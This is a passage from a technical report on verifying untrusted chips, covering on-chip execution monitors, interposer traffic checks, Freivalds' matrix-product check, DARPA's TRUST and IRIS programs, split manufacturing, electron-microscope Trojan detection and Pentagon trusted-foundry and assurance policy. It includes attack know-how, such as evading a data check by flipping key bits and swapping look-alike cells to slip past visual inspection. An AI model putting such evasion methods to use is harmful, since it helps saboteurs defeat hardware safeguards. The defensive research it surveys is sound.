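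The monitor would also miss whole categories of Trojan by design. Bilzor divides a processor's circuits into five types, and the monitor covers only those that control the flow of instructions, not data paths, memory, arithmetic, or the circuits for testing and debugging. If a Trojan made the processor give the wrong answer when adding two particular numbers, the processor would still go through the same states as for a correct addition, so the monitor would not detect it. Bilzor suggests a separate type of check for each of the other categories but did not build them.

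This kind of monitor is also limited in theory to enforcing rules whose violation can be detected from what has happened so far in a single run, such as "never go from state A to state B". A rule that no secret may leak is often not of this kind, because checking whether an output depends on a secret may require comparing it with what the processor would have produced if the secret had been different.

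Even for control circuits, the monitor requires a good deal of trust in the host's design. Bilzor derives the table of permitted moves from that design, so the table might include the behavior of a Trojan inserted earlier as normal. He therefore includes a search for malicious functions at the design stage. This dependence on the design makes the monitor better suited to a trusted design from an untrusted factory than to an untrusted design. The factory could also tamper with the posts so that they carry the expected signals while the processor does something else.

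Adding the monitor did not slow the ZPU. When Bilzor compiled the processor for an FPGA, its maximum speed was 228 megahertz with or without the monitor. It is less clear how large the table would be for a modern processor. In the design language he used, each signal can have nine values, so 50 signals have 9^50, or about 5 × 10^47, possible combinations. The ZPU needed only 112 entries because its design allows very few of these combinations. Bilzor hoped the same would be true of other processors but had not yet tried a more complex one.

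### Checking traffic in the interposer

If a monitor depends on connections inside the host, anyone involved in designing or making the host could alter those connections so that they fail or supply false data. *An Interposer-Based Root of Trust* (Nabeel, Ashraf and colleagues, 2019) points out this weakness in a footnote about the stacked control plane.

Their alternative, developed at New York University, checks the traffic between chiplets and leaves the inside of the chiplets alone. The chiplets sit side by side on an active interposer and can communicate only through its circuits. The interposer can identify the sender of a request by the physical connection on which it arrives, so it does not have to rely on the chiplet to identify itself. A chiplet therefore can't impersonate another or read messages not meant for it.

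The test design had four processor chiplets, each with 16 small ARM cores, and four memory chiplets of one megabyte each. A monitor in the interposer stood in front of each memory chiplet and checked every request in two ways:

- The address check looks at who is asking, which part of memory they want, and whether they want to read or write. Unless a rule permits the request, the monitor blocks it.
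- The data check looks at the value that a chiplet is trying to write. It can stop a particular value, such as a secret key, from reaching shared memory. This check delays every write by one clock cycle.

When the monitor blocks a request, the memory never receives it and the sender gets an error message. Only a trusted control unit can change the rules. This unit could be outside the package, or it could be a trusted processor stacked on the interposer.

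Nabeel and colleagues simulated four attacks, and the monitors blocked all of them. In the first, a core tried to use memory outside its permitted range. In the second, a core tried to write a secret key into shared memory. In the third, two cores did the same calculation as a check on each other, and one tried to read or change the other's result. In the fourth, a core tried to clear a marker that showed another core was using a shared resource.

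These tests show that the rules work as intended. They are weaker evidence of how the rules would perform against an inventive attacker, because the team wrote a suitable rule for each attack beforehand. The data check in particular looks easy to evade because it compares the written value with a list. A malicious core that had the key could flip all the key's bits before writing it, and the altered value would not match. The address check is more robust because it does not depend on recognizing the content.

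The team produced a full layout of the system and estimated its delay and power. They did this for two manufacturing processes, since a trusted factory might only offer an older one:

| Version of the interposer | Delay | Power |
|---|---|---|
| 65 nm, no security checks | 10.5 ns | 347 mW |
| 65 nm, with checks | 12.6 ns | 396 mW |
| 90 nm, with checks | 17.2 ns | 450 mW |

In the same process, the checks added about 20% to the delay and 14% to the power. The version with a 90-nanometer interposer had about 64% more delay and 30% more power than the unprotected system. Some of that increase comes from the older process itself, but the amount is unknown because there is no unprotected 90-nanometer version to compare it with. Still, a buyer whose only trusted factory is a generation behind would have to accept the whole increase. The security circuits more than doubled the area of the interposer's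 logic, but they fit in otherwise empty space, so the interposer did not need to be larger.

Nabeel and colleagues say their concept requires no assurance about the processor chiplets, which may run malicious code or contain Trojans. This claim is stronger than Huffmire and colleagues' and is justified for the traffic that the interposer controls. It doesn't cover work inside a processor chiplet, which could calculate something forbidden or get its own results wrong without making a forbidden memory request. The study excludes Trojans in the memory chiplets and leaks through side channels such as power use.

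The interposer has to be completely trustworthy. Nabeel and colleagues write that "any risk of malicious modifications cannot be tolerated" in its manufacture. They consider the cost manageable because its circuits are fairly simple.

Nabeel and colleagues also mention a version with a separate security chiplet on a passive interposer, which would contain only wiring. All traffic would have to pass through the security chiplet, which could create a bottleneck. This version looks more like an ordinary commercial package, but an untrusted factory that made the security chiplet could put a Trojan in it, as with SHIELD's dielet. They avoid this problem by assuming that a trusted facility makes the chiplet. The passive interposer would also need inspection, since an extra wire between two chiplets would bypass the checks.

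### Checking results instead of signals

An interposer that monitors only traffic cannot verify that a chiplet has calculated correctly. A trusted chip could repeat the calculation, but it would need to be about as powerful as the untrusted one. The alternative is a check that takes much less computation than the calculation itself. Huffmire and colleagues mention an early design of this type, DIVA, in which a small hardware unit checks the results of a much larger and more complex processor.

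Some calculations have a mathematical shortcut. A good example is matrix multiplication, which makes up most of the work in running and training AI models. Suppose an untrusted chip receives two tables of numbers, A and B, each with n rows and n columns, and returns a table C that it claims is their product. The usual method of multiplying them takes about n³ steps. The Latvian computer scientist Rūsiņš Freivalds devised a much cheaper check in the 1970s:

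1. The trusted chip waits until the untrusted chip has committed itself to C.
2. It picks a random list r of n zeros and ones.
3. It calculates A(Br) and Cr, and accepts C only if they are equal.

If C is correct, the two results always match. If C is wrong anywhere, they match at most half the time, so 20 rounds with fresh random lists leave less than a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a wrong answer. The untrusted chip must not have r before it returns C, or it could prepare a wrong C that passes.

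Each round multiplies a table by a list three times, which takes about 3n² steps. For n = 4,096:

- Full multiplication: 4,096³ ≈ 69 billion steps.
- Twenty rounds of checking: 20 × 3 × 4,096² ≈ 1 billion steps.

The check takes about one sixty-eighth as much arithmetic as the computation it verifies, so a trusted chip could do arithmetic 68 times more slowly than the untrusted one and still keep up. An older manufacturing process might therefore be good enough. But the trusted chip also has to read all three tables, about 50 million numbers, and the connection might limit its speed more than the arithmetic does. AI processors usually round their results, so the two sides of the check would match only approximately, and any tolerance for rounding would also let through small deliberate errors.

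Most calculations have no such shortcut. For these, cryptographers have developed methods in which the untrusted chip produces a proof along with its result, and the trusted chip verifies the proof with much less work than repeating the calculation. But producing the proof typically takes the untrusted chip far more work than the calculation itself. The method is worthwhile only if the trusted chip is so much slower or more expensive that running the calculation there would be worse still.

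Checking results does not depend on the fifth premise of the stacked design. However a Trojan in the untrusted chip works, if it changes the answer, that answer will almost certainly fail the check. The trusted chip and its source of random numbers still have to be sound. The check also covers only the answer it receives, so an untrusted chip could return a correct product every time while copying the data elsewhere or running an unreported calculation in between.

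## Controlled tests of methods for checking untrusted chips

The designers of stacked monitors and security interposers assumed that a trusted factory would make the part that does the checking. A buyer without such a factory could order the security die elsewhere and examine it on delivery, but would still have to trust the die's manufacturer unless the examination reliably detected deliberate changes.

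In 2005 the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the Pentagon, warned that no existing test could detect a sabotaged chip, according to Defense Industry Daily's *Secure Semiconductors*. DARPA responded with TRUST, which looked for changes to a known design, and then with IRIS, which examined chips whose full design the buyer did not have. SHIELD later dealt with the supply chain after manufacture. IARPA, the research agency of the US intelligence services, instead tried withholding part of the design from the factory.

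### How TRUST scored detection

DARPA awarded the first TRUST contracts in October 2007. Raytheon received $11.9 million to lead the first phase of work on detection methods, and the University of Southern California received $13 million to supply test chips through early 2012.

DARPA separated the people who set the test from those who took it. *Trust in Integrated Circuits* (Collins, 2008) lists a red team led by MIT Lincoln Laboratory, a test-chip team at the University of Southern California and a scoring team at Johns Hopkins University. All the contractors worked on the same test chips and design files. Bilzor's test of his execution monitor did not separate these roles.

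The program covered changes made during design, changes made by an outside factory, and changes to the configuration file that an FPGA loads. To check a factory's work, engineers strip a finished chip layer by layer, image each layer, reconstruct the circuit and compare it with the design file sent to the factory. They have to allow for some differences, because factories routinely adjust the metal patterns to keep each layer flat. DARPA allowed the contractors to take apart only one chip of each design.

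According to DARPA's *TRUST* page, any change to the chip counted as the signal, whether or not it was malicious. This simplifies scoring because the examiners don't have to guess the purpose of a change.

Wilt, Meitzler and DeVale (2008), in *Metrics for TRUST in Integrated Circuits*, define two measures:

- The detection probability is the share of changed transistors that the method finds.
- The false-alarm probability is the share of unchanged transistors that it wrongly flags.

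A method needs a good score on both detection and false alarms, since one that flagged every transistor would detect every change. In the first phase, contractors had 480 hours of human and machine time to examine a chip of 100,000 transistors. They had to find 90% of the changes made by a factory or in an FPGA file, and 80% of those made during the design of a custom chip. They could wrongly flag at most 0.1% of unchanged transistors, or about 100 on a chip with no changes. Later phases had larger chips, less time and stricter rates.

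Wilt and colleagues also calculated how much testing these goals require. To show a 90% detection rate with 90% confidence, a method must find all of 21 changed transistors, or at least 913 of 1,000. To show the false-alarm rate with the same confidence, it can raise no more than 87 false alarms in 100,000 transistors. A method that examines individual transistors may therefore need only one test chip, while a method that produces a single result for the whole chip would need many. As in any controlled test, the confidence applies only to the kinds of change the testers chose.

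Wilt and colleagues want each design examined separately, even if the factory's earlier chips were sound, because an adversary might alter only the one design that is worth the risk. The Pentagon's later quantifiable assurance approach also relies on measured evidence.

The public accounts of TRUST give its targets, but not its measured detection rates or the kinds of change its methods missed. DARPA paid Raytheon a further $10.7 million for each of the second and third phases. Each phase had pass-or-fail milestones, so these payments suggest that the early results were good enough to continue.

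### IRIS and chips without a complete design

TRUST's methods need a trusted design for comparison, but the buyer of an off-the-shelf chip usually has only a data sheet. DARPA began IRIS in 2010 to develop nondestructive ways to work out what such a chip does. The program combined imaging with software that recognizes transistors and reconstructs the connections between them. DARPA's *IRIS* page calls the reconstruction problem NP-complete, which means no known method solves every case quickly as circuits grow.

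Even with a perfect reconstruction, an extra circuit would be hard to judge in IRIS because it might be an undocumented feature that the manufacturer had included for ordinary reasons, whereas in TRUST any extra circuit was by definition a change. Collins notes that design blocks from other companies often contain unused functions and that FPGAs may have private functions.

IRIS also tried to predict a chip's useful life from a few samples and the known ways transistors and wires age. This matters for security because a factory could deliberately make a chip that works at first but fails early. According to USC Viterbi's *Good Chip, Bad Chip, Evil Chip* (2011), the University of Southern California planned about ten chip designs over three years for the program's tests, building on its work for TRUST.

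In *DARPA Technology Identifies Counterfeit Microelectronics*, DARPA (2014) announced that SRI had delivered an IRIS tool, a scanning microscope, to the Navy's Crane center. The microscope moves a narrow infrared laser beam across a chip and reveals how its circuits are built and what they do, without destroying them. Crane planned to use it on suspect chips, including some that police had seized. The delivery is good evidence that the Navy found the tool useful against counterfeits, but weaker evidence that it can detect hidden Trojans, because the announcement gives no detection or false-alarm rate.

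### Split manufacturing

A chip's transistors are at the bottom, with several layers of metal wiring above them. In split manufacturing, an advanced outside factory makes the transistors and the lowest wiring, and a trusted factory adds the rest. The trusted factory can be older, because the upper wires are larger and easier to make. The outside factory never sees the complete circuit, so it should have trouble deciding where a Trojan would be useful.

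*A Survey on Split Manufacturing* (Perez and Pagliarini, 2020) traces split manufacturing to a white paper that Carnegie Mellon and Stanford sent to DARPA around 2006. IARPA took up the idea in 2011 with its Trusted Integrated Chips program. GlobalFoundries made the transistors, IBM's plant in Burlington added the wiring, and six organizations designed test circuits (IFTLE, *IARPA Trusted Integrated Chips program (TIC); The Apple A7*, 2013). The program started with a 130-nanometer process, aimed to reach 22 nanometers within five years, and was moving to 65 nanometers by late 2013.

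Splitting a chip's manufacturing between two factories works. Perez and Pagliarini cite test chips with almost no faults and a performance loss of about 5%. But the two factories' processes have to match where the wires meet, and designers may have to redo memory blocks that extend above the split. Tashdid and colleagues add that depending on a trusted wiring factory limits how far the method can scale.

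It is less clear how well the method hides the circuit. Layout software places connected parts close together to keep wires short, so an attacker at the first factory can join each loose end to the nearest plausible partner. Better attacks also use clues such as signal timing and the direction in which a cut wire was heading. Perez and Pagliarini compiled the results:

| Circuit size (logic gates) | Clues used | Hidden connections recovered |
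|---|---|---|
| 3,513, laid out in separate blocks | Distance | 94% |
| 3,513, laid out as a whole | Distance | 42% |
| 3,513, laid out as a whole | Distance, timing, electrical load and wire direction | 93% |
| 94,249 | Same four clues | 17% |
| 847,000 | Distance between parts | 5% |

Large circuits are harder to reconstruct. This protects well against copying, which requires nearly every connection, but an attacker inserting a Trojan may need only a few. On the largest circuit, another search method produced a list of candidates that included the correct partner 82% of the time.

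The attacks have also improved. In *Attacking Split Manufacturing from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2020), Li, Knechtel and colleagues trained a neural network on layout clues. On a set of small circuits, it was 1.21 times as accurate as an earlier attack when the split came after the first metal layer and 1.12 times as accurate when it came after the third. It ran in less than 1% of the earlier attack's time.

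An attacker who also has a finished chip can do much better. Two attacks in the survey use a logic solver to rule out wiring patterns that would not behave like the working chip. They recovered circuits logically equivalent to the originals, including the one with 94,249 gates. Because these attacks need a finished chip, they would come too late for the first production run but in time for the next. Perez and Pagliarini conclude that split manufacturing gives no protection if the attacker already has the full circuit description. An owner who published the design for outside review would therefore lose that protection.

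Multi-chip packages allow a similar division. *2.5D Root of Trust* (2026) proposes hiding the connections between chiplets in the interposer, so that the chiplet factories cannot see how their parts fit into the system. This is more useful for a general-purpose chiplet than for a security die, because a factory that makes a die full of encryption circuits can guess its purpose without seeing the rest of the package.

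### Public results from chip imaging

The most informative public test came from Ruhr University Bochum and the Max Planck Institute for Security and Privacy in 2023. The researchers had four chips, made in 90-, 65-, 40- and 28-nanometer processes, and the chips' design files. One researcher altered the files in 40 places. The others, without knowing what had changed or where, then took several thousand electron-microscope images of the chips' lowest layers and looked for mismatches with the files.

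Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the researchers found 37 of the 40 changes and missed three, all on the 28-nanometer chip. The software also flagged about 500 unaltered cells out of more than 1.5 million, or roughly one in 3,000. (A standard cell is a ready-made group of transistors that performs one small logical operation.) With only 40 changes tested, the true detection rate for this kind of change could plausibly be from 80% to 98%. The researchers also made the changes in files rather than in silicon, and a real attacker might choose changes that are harder to see.

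Dorschel, Walendy and colleagues examined that possibility with the same images in *Hardware Trojans from Invisible Inversions* (2026). In all four processes, they found pairs of cells that perform different operations but look the same or nearly so. The cells were most alike at 28 nanometers, where five pairs had identical visible contacts. The Bochum team had hoped that cleaner samples and better microscopes would fix the misses, but because of this similarity, better images would help only up to a point.

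Their improved software caught every change in the original 2023 test. But they also designed, though did not manufacture, two altered versions of a small open-source processor. In both, swapping a few look-alike cells disabled a security check, and they expect visual inspection to miss these swaps.

The designer can remedy this before manufacture by leaving out the troublesome cell types. Omitting nine of them from the 28-nanometer design added only 0.013% to its area and 0.022% to its power use. A factory could still insert one of those cells, but the inserted cell would no longer resemble any that belonged in the design.

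This remedy applies only to swapped cells. Dorschel and colleagues exclude subtler changes, such as altering the impurities that determine how a transistor behaves. Special microscopy can reveal some of these, but *Two Countermeasures Against Hardware Trojans Exploiting Non-Zero Aliasing Probability of BIST* (2015) cites an estimate that high-quality images of the contact layer, just above the transistors, cost 16 times as much as images of a metal layer.

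Detailed inspection also destroys the chip. The USC Information Sciences Institute lists DARPA-funded work on high-resolution X-ray inspection among its projects. X-rays could in principle be used to check every chip and leave it usable. Dorschel and colleagues write that current non-destructive methods either need a particle accelerator as their X-ray source or cannot show enough detail.

Inspection of the newest chips is further behind. In *SoK*, Karadağ, Klix and colleagues (2026) reviewed 187 papers on reverse engineering hardware. Most of the chip studies that named a process dealt with 180 to 28 nanometers, and only four covered 22 nanometers or below. The review concludes that current processes cannot be properly verified and that no error-free method exists even for older ones. The reviewers could reproduce key results from only seven of the papers, mainly because few came with usable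 software and data. Government and commercial laboratories may be well ahead, but they have little reason to publish what they can do.

### Substituted dies and altered designs

Because detailed examination destroys a die, a buyer can examine only a sample. Suppose someone has replaced 1% of the dies in a large batch with fakes, and the buyer examines 300 dies chosen at random. If each examination is reliable, the probability of finding at least one fake is

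1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95.

The dies must be a random sample, because a supplier who chose them could leave out the fakes. If the examination detected a fake only half the time, the probability of finding at least one would fall to 78%, and the buyer would need about 600 dies to get back to 95%. The original sample would contain three fakes on average, so an examination that wrongly flagged 1% of genuine dies would produce about as many false alarms as correct detections.

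A change to the design itself is different because it is in every die. Finding it depends on whether the examination can detect such a change, so examining 300 dies is no better than examining one.

| Dies affected | Chance of recognizing an affected die | Chance of finding at least one among 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100% | 95% |
| 1% | 50% | 78% |
| 0.1% | 100% | 26% |
| All | 100% | 100% |
| All | 0% | 0% |

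Examining more samples can still help find a design change that examiners missed by accident. In the Bochum test, a speck of dust could hide a whole row of cells on the 28-nanometer chip. If dust hid the altered cell in half of all samples, examining five dies would give a 97% chance of at least one clear view. But more samples won't help if the altered cell looks exactly like the correct one, because it will look that way in every sample.

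The time required is another reason to examine only a few dies in great detail for design changes and many more with a quicker method for substitutions. At TRUST's first-phase limit of 480 hours per chip, 300 full examinations would take 144,000 hours, or more than 16 years of continuous work.

### Small dies on older processes

A security die should be much easier to examine than the accelerator beside it. DARPA's limit for a SHIELD dielet was 100,000 transistors, the same number as in TRUST's first-phase goal, whereas a large modern processor has many billions. The Bochum test's false-alarm rate gives an idea of the difference, assuming four transistors per cell:

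- A security die with 100,000 transistors has about 25,000 cells, which would produce about 8 false alarms.
- A processor with 10 billion transistors has about 2.5 billion cells, which would produce about 830,000.

An expert could investigate eight false alarms in an afternoon. Experts could also review the whole design of a small die before manufacture, which is necessary because comparing a chip with its design file cannot reveal a Trojan already in the file.

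An older process should also make changes easier to find, since the Bochum team found every change in chips made at 40 nanometers and above. Neither SHIELD prototype would have had this advantage, because SRI used a 28-nanometer process and Northrop Grumman a 14-nanometer one. If SRI's circuit scaled in proportion to the process, a 65-nanometer version would be about 230 micrometers on a side instead of 100. The extra cost would be small compared with the price of an accelerator. Speed could be a bigger obstacle, since a die that monitors fast memory traffic may need a newer process than one that only answers challenges.

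Older processes also have problems. Dorschel and colleagues found one pair of cells with identical contacts at 90 nanometers and another at 40. At 65 nanometers no pair matched exactly, but bright spots in the images caused extra false alarms. A designer would have to check the cells the factory offers and avoid those that look alike.

The evidence is thinnest for the parts that distinguish a security die from ordinary logic. The Bochum test covered standard cells, but a security die may also contain tamper sensors, a PUF and memory that holds a secret key. These rely on stored charge, special materials or tiny manufacturing variations, so a correct layout does not show that they work as intended. There is also no public test in which a factory built altered security dies and independent examiners tried to pick them out. Such a test would provide only weak evidence unless the people choosing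 the alterations knew the examiners' methods and tried to defeat them.

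## The procurement record on who counts as a trusted supplier

Inspection can't reliably find every hidden change, so the Department of Defense has also tried to control who makes its chips. From 2003 it relied mainly on accredited suppliers, and later it began asking commercial factories for evidence about each chip. This history shows what a cautious buyer accepted when it needed many working chips, and why it had to keep revising its rules.

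### The contract with IBM

In 2003 Paul Wolfowitz, then deputy secretary of defense, issued a strategy for obtaining trusted chips. A year later the Defense Department and the National Security Agency (NSA) set up an office to carry it out, and the office signed a contract with IBM that started the Trusted Foundry Program. According to speakers at the National Academies workshop, the contract guaranteed the government access to advanced factories, which its orders were too small to secure on their own.

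A trusted foundry can add security steps to a commercial process instead of running a separate production line, an arrangement that *NDAA 2023 Mandated Independent Review of USD (R&E) Microelectronics Quantifiable Assurance Effort* (Coleman, 2023) calls an "overlay". For example, people with security clearances may oversee the handling of wafers and masks, and packaging may take place in rooms approved for classified work. Congress ordered the review, and Coleman, the Air Force's chief scientist, led a panel of 27 experts from government, industry and universities.

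The panel found that the extra steps mainly protect secrets by keeping classified designs away from people without clearance. Nobody independently verifies that the chips are free of tampering, because the program assumes that the manufacturer's ordinary controls ensure this. "Trusted foundry" therefore means only that the factory is allowed to handle secrets.

### What accreditation covers

The Defense Microelectronics Activity (DMEA), a Pentagon agency, accredits other suppliers. The Department of War, as the Department of Defense now also calls itself, expects four things of a trusted source:

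- It keeps an assured chain of custody for both classified and unclassified chips.
- It faces no reasonable threat of a disruption in supply.
- It prevents tampering, whether deliberate or accidental.
- It protects the chips from reverse engineering and from attempts to find their weaknesses.

Defense Microelectronics Activity's *Microelectronics Trusted Source* (2018), an accreditation certificate issued to a division of BAE Systems, expresses the Pentagon's "confidence" in the company's ability to deliver trusted foundry goods and services. It took effect in January 2018, with a renewal date two years later, and lists the fields it covers. The certificate records a judgment about the organization and includes no test results for particular chips.

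The 2012 instruction requiring accredited suppliers for custom chips applies to the more critical systems. The Department of Defense's *DoD Assured Microelectronics Policy* (2014) quotes a Senate committee's description of these as national security systems, systems in the top mission category, and other critical military and intelligence systems. The instruction originally called for a trusted supplier accredited by the agency. By 2016 an amendment called for a trusted supplier "using trusted processes". The new wording seems to close a loophole, since a company may run both accredited and ordinary processes, and a buyer could have read the old text as accepting chips from either.

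An Air Force investigator told a National Academies workshop that vendors of embedded systems, small computers inside larger equipment, rarely hand over design documents or say where their parts come from, so parts from unspecified suppliers end up doing critical jobs such as generating random numbers. Participants also heard that at least half of the parts the Air Force buys to maintain older equipment come from the gray market, outside the original manufacturers' sales channels. One participant called lax enforcement by program offices one of the biggest problems. A Pentagon official estimated that a new policy could take up to two years to write and two more to implement.

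### The sale of IBM's factories

In 2015 Kristen Baldwin, a senior Pentagon official, told Congress that DMEA had accredited 72 suppliers, 22 of which could provide full foundry service. However, only IBM's former factories offered the most advanced accredited processes. Baldwin later warned that relying on a sole source carried risk, and the National Academies proceedings show how that risk had already materialized.

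In late 2014, the year the government renewed the contract, IBM announced that it would sell its chip business to GlobalFoundries. According to Coleman, IBM paid GlobalFoundries $1.5 billion to take it. Because GlobalFoundries was foreign-owned, the sale voided the security clearance at both factories that the program used. The factories could still have made identical chips, but they no longer met the rules for handling secrets.

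The committee that reviews foreign purchases of US companies gave the Pentagon some leverage. GlobalFoundries promised uninterrupted trusted service until at least 2018 for the processes under contract, and agreed to give notice before closing a production line. The Pentagon also planned to help weapons programs make lifetime buys, which means purchasing all the chips of one type that they expect to need. These measures gave the Pentagon more time, but a lifetime buy works only for a finished design.

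Bernstein, who was then running SHIELD at DARPA, was premature in telling the workshop that for advanced chips "the trusted foundry era is over". In March 2023 DMEA accredited GlobalFoundries' 12-nanometer process at Malta, New York. DMEA's director, in a statement carried by Silicon Semiconductor, called this the most advanced process for custom chips at any accredited supplier. But leading commercial factories had already reached 3 nanometers, and Coleman's panel found no plan to accredit any process more advanced than 12 nanometers.

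One of the old IBM factories, in East Fishkill, New York, later passed from GlobalFoundries to the chipmaker onsemi. I-Connect007's *onsemi East Fishkill Fab Accredited as Trusted Foundry by Department of Defense* (2024) reports its accreditation under onsemi. The site has thus served the government under three companies in about a decade. A factory can keep its accreditation after a sale if the new owner wants the business and the government approves, but neither is guaranteed.

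### A military GPS chip that no accredited factory could make

The NDIA, a defense industry association, warned that the lack of accredited factories for advanced chips would lead to more and more waivers of the 2012 rule. A chip for new military GPS receivers became the test case. It had to receive M-code, an encrypted signal that resists jamming and false signals, and fit in a small, low-power device. No accredited factory had a process that met the requirements.

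Coleman recounts that the program first asked for relief from the rule, and the Pentagon refused. The team then drew up a list of protective measures it could apply at a commercial factory and argued that together they met the program's security needs. The Pentagon approved this as a pilot. Gaining access to the technology took more than two years.

US arms-export rules, which restrict who may see military technical data, were a second obstacle. The team kept the military features out of the design sent to the factory and planned to reveal them only when someone programmed the finished chips. The State Department agreed that the chips, as manufactured, did not fall under the stricter arms-export rules. SHIELD had divided the work similarly, with its dielets leaving the production line without keys. Both approaches limit what the factory learns and rely more on the people who program the chips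 afterward.

The program required its vendors to give government laboratories all design information, but confidentiality agreements with outside suppliers kept important blocks out of the files. The laboratories therefore had trouble rebuilding the design to check it independently. In 2023 the chip was still in design and verification, so the pilot had shown that a program could get approval for a commercial factory, but not yet that the resulting chips were sound.

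### What quantifiable assurance measures

The method that grew out of the GPS chip is called quantifiable assurance. Its premise is that a modern factory already records almost everything that happens to a wafer, for quality control, and that an independent reviewer can search the same records for signs of tampering. The reviewer might ask:

- Did the layout software arrange the circuit in a way that prevents or exposes an added Trojan?
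- Did a batch of wafers wait unusually long between two steps, which might have given someone time to tamper with it?
- Did the factory process this customer's batch differently from others?
- Did it make more chips than the customer ordered?

The answers to these questions don't measure how trustworthy a chip is. Coleman's panel called the name a misnomer because people can evaluate evidence for assurance but can't measure assurance itself. The questions have no equivalent of the detection and false-alarm rates that DARPA set for TRUST.

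False alarms would matter a good deal. Suppose a batch goes through 1,000 recorded steps, and the check on each step wrongly flags one honest batch in 1,000. If the errors are independent, the chance that an honest batch gets at least one flag is

1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 63%.

Reviewers would have to explain away most of the flags, or loosen the checks and risk missing a real attack. Comparing several records could help, since an odd delay means little by itself but is more suspicious when a changed measurement follows it. The panel noted that such comparisons are very hard to do by hand and that tools for them did not yet exist.

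### Where the panel saw the most risk

The panel also rated the risk at each step in making a custom chip, given the protections then available:

| Step | Risk of tampering | Risk of disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Design | High | Depends on the program |
| Verification of the design | Medium-high | Depends on the program |
| Mask making | Medium-low | Low |
| Wafer fabrication | Medium-low | Low |
| Packaging | High | Medium-high |
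| Testing of finished chips | High | Medium-high |
| Configuration and programming | High | Depends on the program |

The panel's assessments are expert judgments, not counts of attacks. The Pentagon had put most of its effort into mask making and wafer fabrication, where the panel considered undetected tampering extremely difficult in a state-of-the-art factory. The panel wanted new money to go to design, packaging, testing and programming instead.

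The ratings are awkward for a security die because its installation and key loading both fall in the high-risk group. The lower rating for wafer fabrication is convincing for an outsider or a single dishonest employee, who would have to get past the factory's own controls, but less so if the factory's managers took part, because they run those controls.

### The pilot on three chips

From November 2021 to August 2023, the Pentagon tried out quantifiable assurance in the Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes (RAMP) program. BAE Systems designed a processor for spacecraft and a chip that mixes digital and analog circuits, and Raytheon designed a transceiver chiplet. Intel made two of the three, and GlobalFoundries made the other. The designers and factories sent their data to the government, and two teams acting as attackers, one from the program and one from outside, briefed Coleman's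 panel.

The companies already collected all the data the draft standard asked for except the country of origin. Both factories delivered what the government requested, and the data covered every threat listed for the lowest assurance level. The reviews also revealed inconsistencies and previously undetected vulnerabilities in the design data.

Getting the data into usable form was harder. Companies compiled it by hand in different formats. Some makers of design software required reviewers to sign confidentiality agreements before seeing the software's output. Licenses for purchased circuit blocks allowed delivery only to named individuals. The panel called sharing proprietary data a major barrier and doubted that the pilot's approach would scale.

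The pilot also left out packaging, which the panel had rated as high-risk. It planted no Trojans to measure how often they would be detected, at least in the published account. It was small, too. By the Pentagon's own figures, the department's pilot programs, including SHIP, had about four full-time staff. The pilot is good evidence that commercial factories can supply this kind of data to a government they want as a customer, but weak evidence that reviewers would use the data to catch a capable attacker.

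### The three assurance levels

The Joint Federated Assurance Center (JFAC), a network of government laboratories, decides which threats a program should address. Its hardware guidance comes from four laboratories, at the NSA, the Air Force, the Navy's Crane center and the Army. The NSA's *Levels of Assurance Definitions and Applications* (2022) defines three levels according to what would happen if a system failed or an adversary took control of it:

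| Level | Consequence of failure or subversion |
|---|---|
| 1 | Meaningful loss of capability, but essential military operations remain available |
| 2 | Grave. Essential operations may suffer, but backups exist and the failure does not spread across many systems |
| 3 | Extremely grave. The failure interrupts essential operations, may spread across many systems, and may threaten the government's existence |

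The official who decides whether a weapons program moves to its next stage sets the level for the whole system. The program's analysts then set a level for each custom component. In the guidance's example, an aircraft needs level 3, so every critical component starts there, and some move down after analysis. In a level 3 system, a component whose failure would cause only an acceptable loss of performance needs level 2, and one whose failure would hardly matter needs level 1.

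A simple component does not automatically get a low level. For example, one that distributes electricity may do nothing secret, but an adversary who controlled it could shut down everything else. The guidance also says that a networked component's level should be at least as high as that of any other component with which it shares a trusted relationship or an unfiltered connection.

By the logic of this last rule, a security die and its host should each need at least the other's level if they are wired together with nothing to filter the signals between them. Huffmire and colleagues argued that a trustworthy die could do useful work beside an untrustworthy host, but the rule allows this only if the connection is filtered well enough.

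Each level also corresponds to a set of attacks, which the laboratories rate by cost and usefulness to the attacker. Cost has three parts:

- **Access** ranges from one easily reached point in the supply chain to several difficult ones.
- **Technology** ranges from existing public methods to ones that are merely feasible.
- **Investment** ranges from minimal resources to a directed national effort.

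An attack's usefulness depends on what it achieves and how well the attacker can aim it, so an attack that disables a chosen system is more useful than one that degrades performance somewhere unpredictable. Programs at level 3 may have to consider even attacks that can't be aimed accurately, and the guidance recommends a separate risk analysis for each level 3 system because no standard list would fit them all. The RAMP pilot tested only level 1, so it provides no evidence about the directed national effort at the top of the scale, which a rival state could mount to defeat a treaty's security die.

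### Who judges the evidence

Under quantifiable assurance, the supplier provides the data and government reviewers analyze it. The laboratories advise on the remaining risk. The program office then decides whether that risk is acceptable, since there is no general pass mark.

Coleman's panel found that the people making these decisions often lacked good advice. Many program offices did not know what the laboratories could do, and the laboratories did not have enough staff or money to help every program. The panel proposed a standards board to define the security overlays, DMEA to accredit them, and a new office to serve as the contact point for programs and suppliers.

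The panel also wanted programs to write assurance cases. An assurance case states a claim about a chip, such as "this chip contains no added circuits", and gives the argument, evidence and assumptions behind it. This format seems sensible for any buyer because it would show, for example, that a claim about tampering depends on the factory's own records being true.

All the reviewers in this arrangement work for the government that will use the chips. They may disagree about cost or risk, but none of them has a reason to reject a sound chip to harm the buyer. The panel knew of no defense program that had made chips to reduce risk regardless of cost. Pentagon acceptance is therefore a compromise among risk, price and schedule, and another country may not find the remaining risk tolerable.

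### Slow guidance

Congress set a January 2021 deadline for standards on trusted supply chains. The DoD Inspector General (2022) found that the Pentagon missed it and attributed this partly to the pandemic, staff turnover and uncertainty about the NSA's role.

The 2022 guidance listed nine planned guides, three each for FPGAs, fully custom chips and off-the-shelf parts, with one per level. NSA's *DoD Microelectronics Guidance*, the agency's list of publications, includes all three FPGA guides, the last from June 2023. The first guide for custom chips, at level 1, followed on August 25, 2026. The list includes none for off-the-shelf parts, which make up most of the microelectronics the Pentagon uses.

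A threat catalog accompanied the August 2026 guide. Intelligence Community News' *NSA releases guidance to address threats in ASIC development* reports that the catalog sorts attacks into 18 categories, including tampering with design requirements, computer systems, design software and purchased circuit blocks. An ASIC, or application-specific integrated circuit, is a custom chip.

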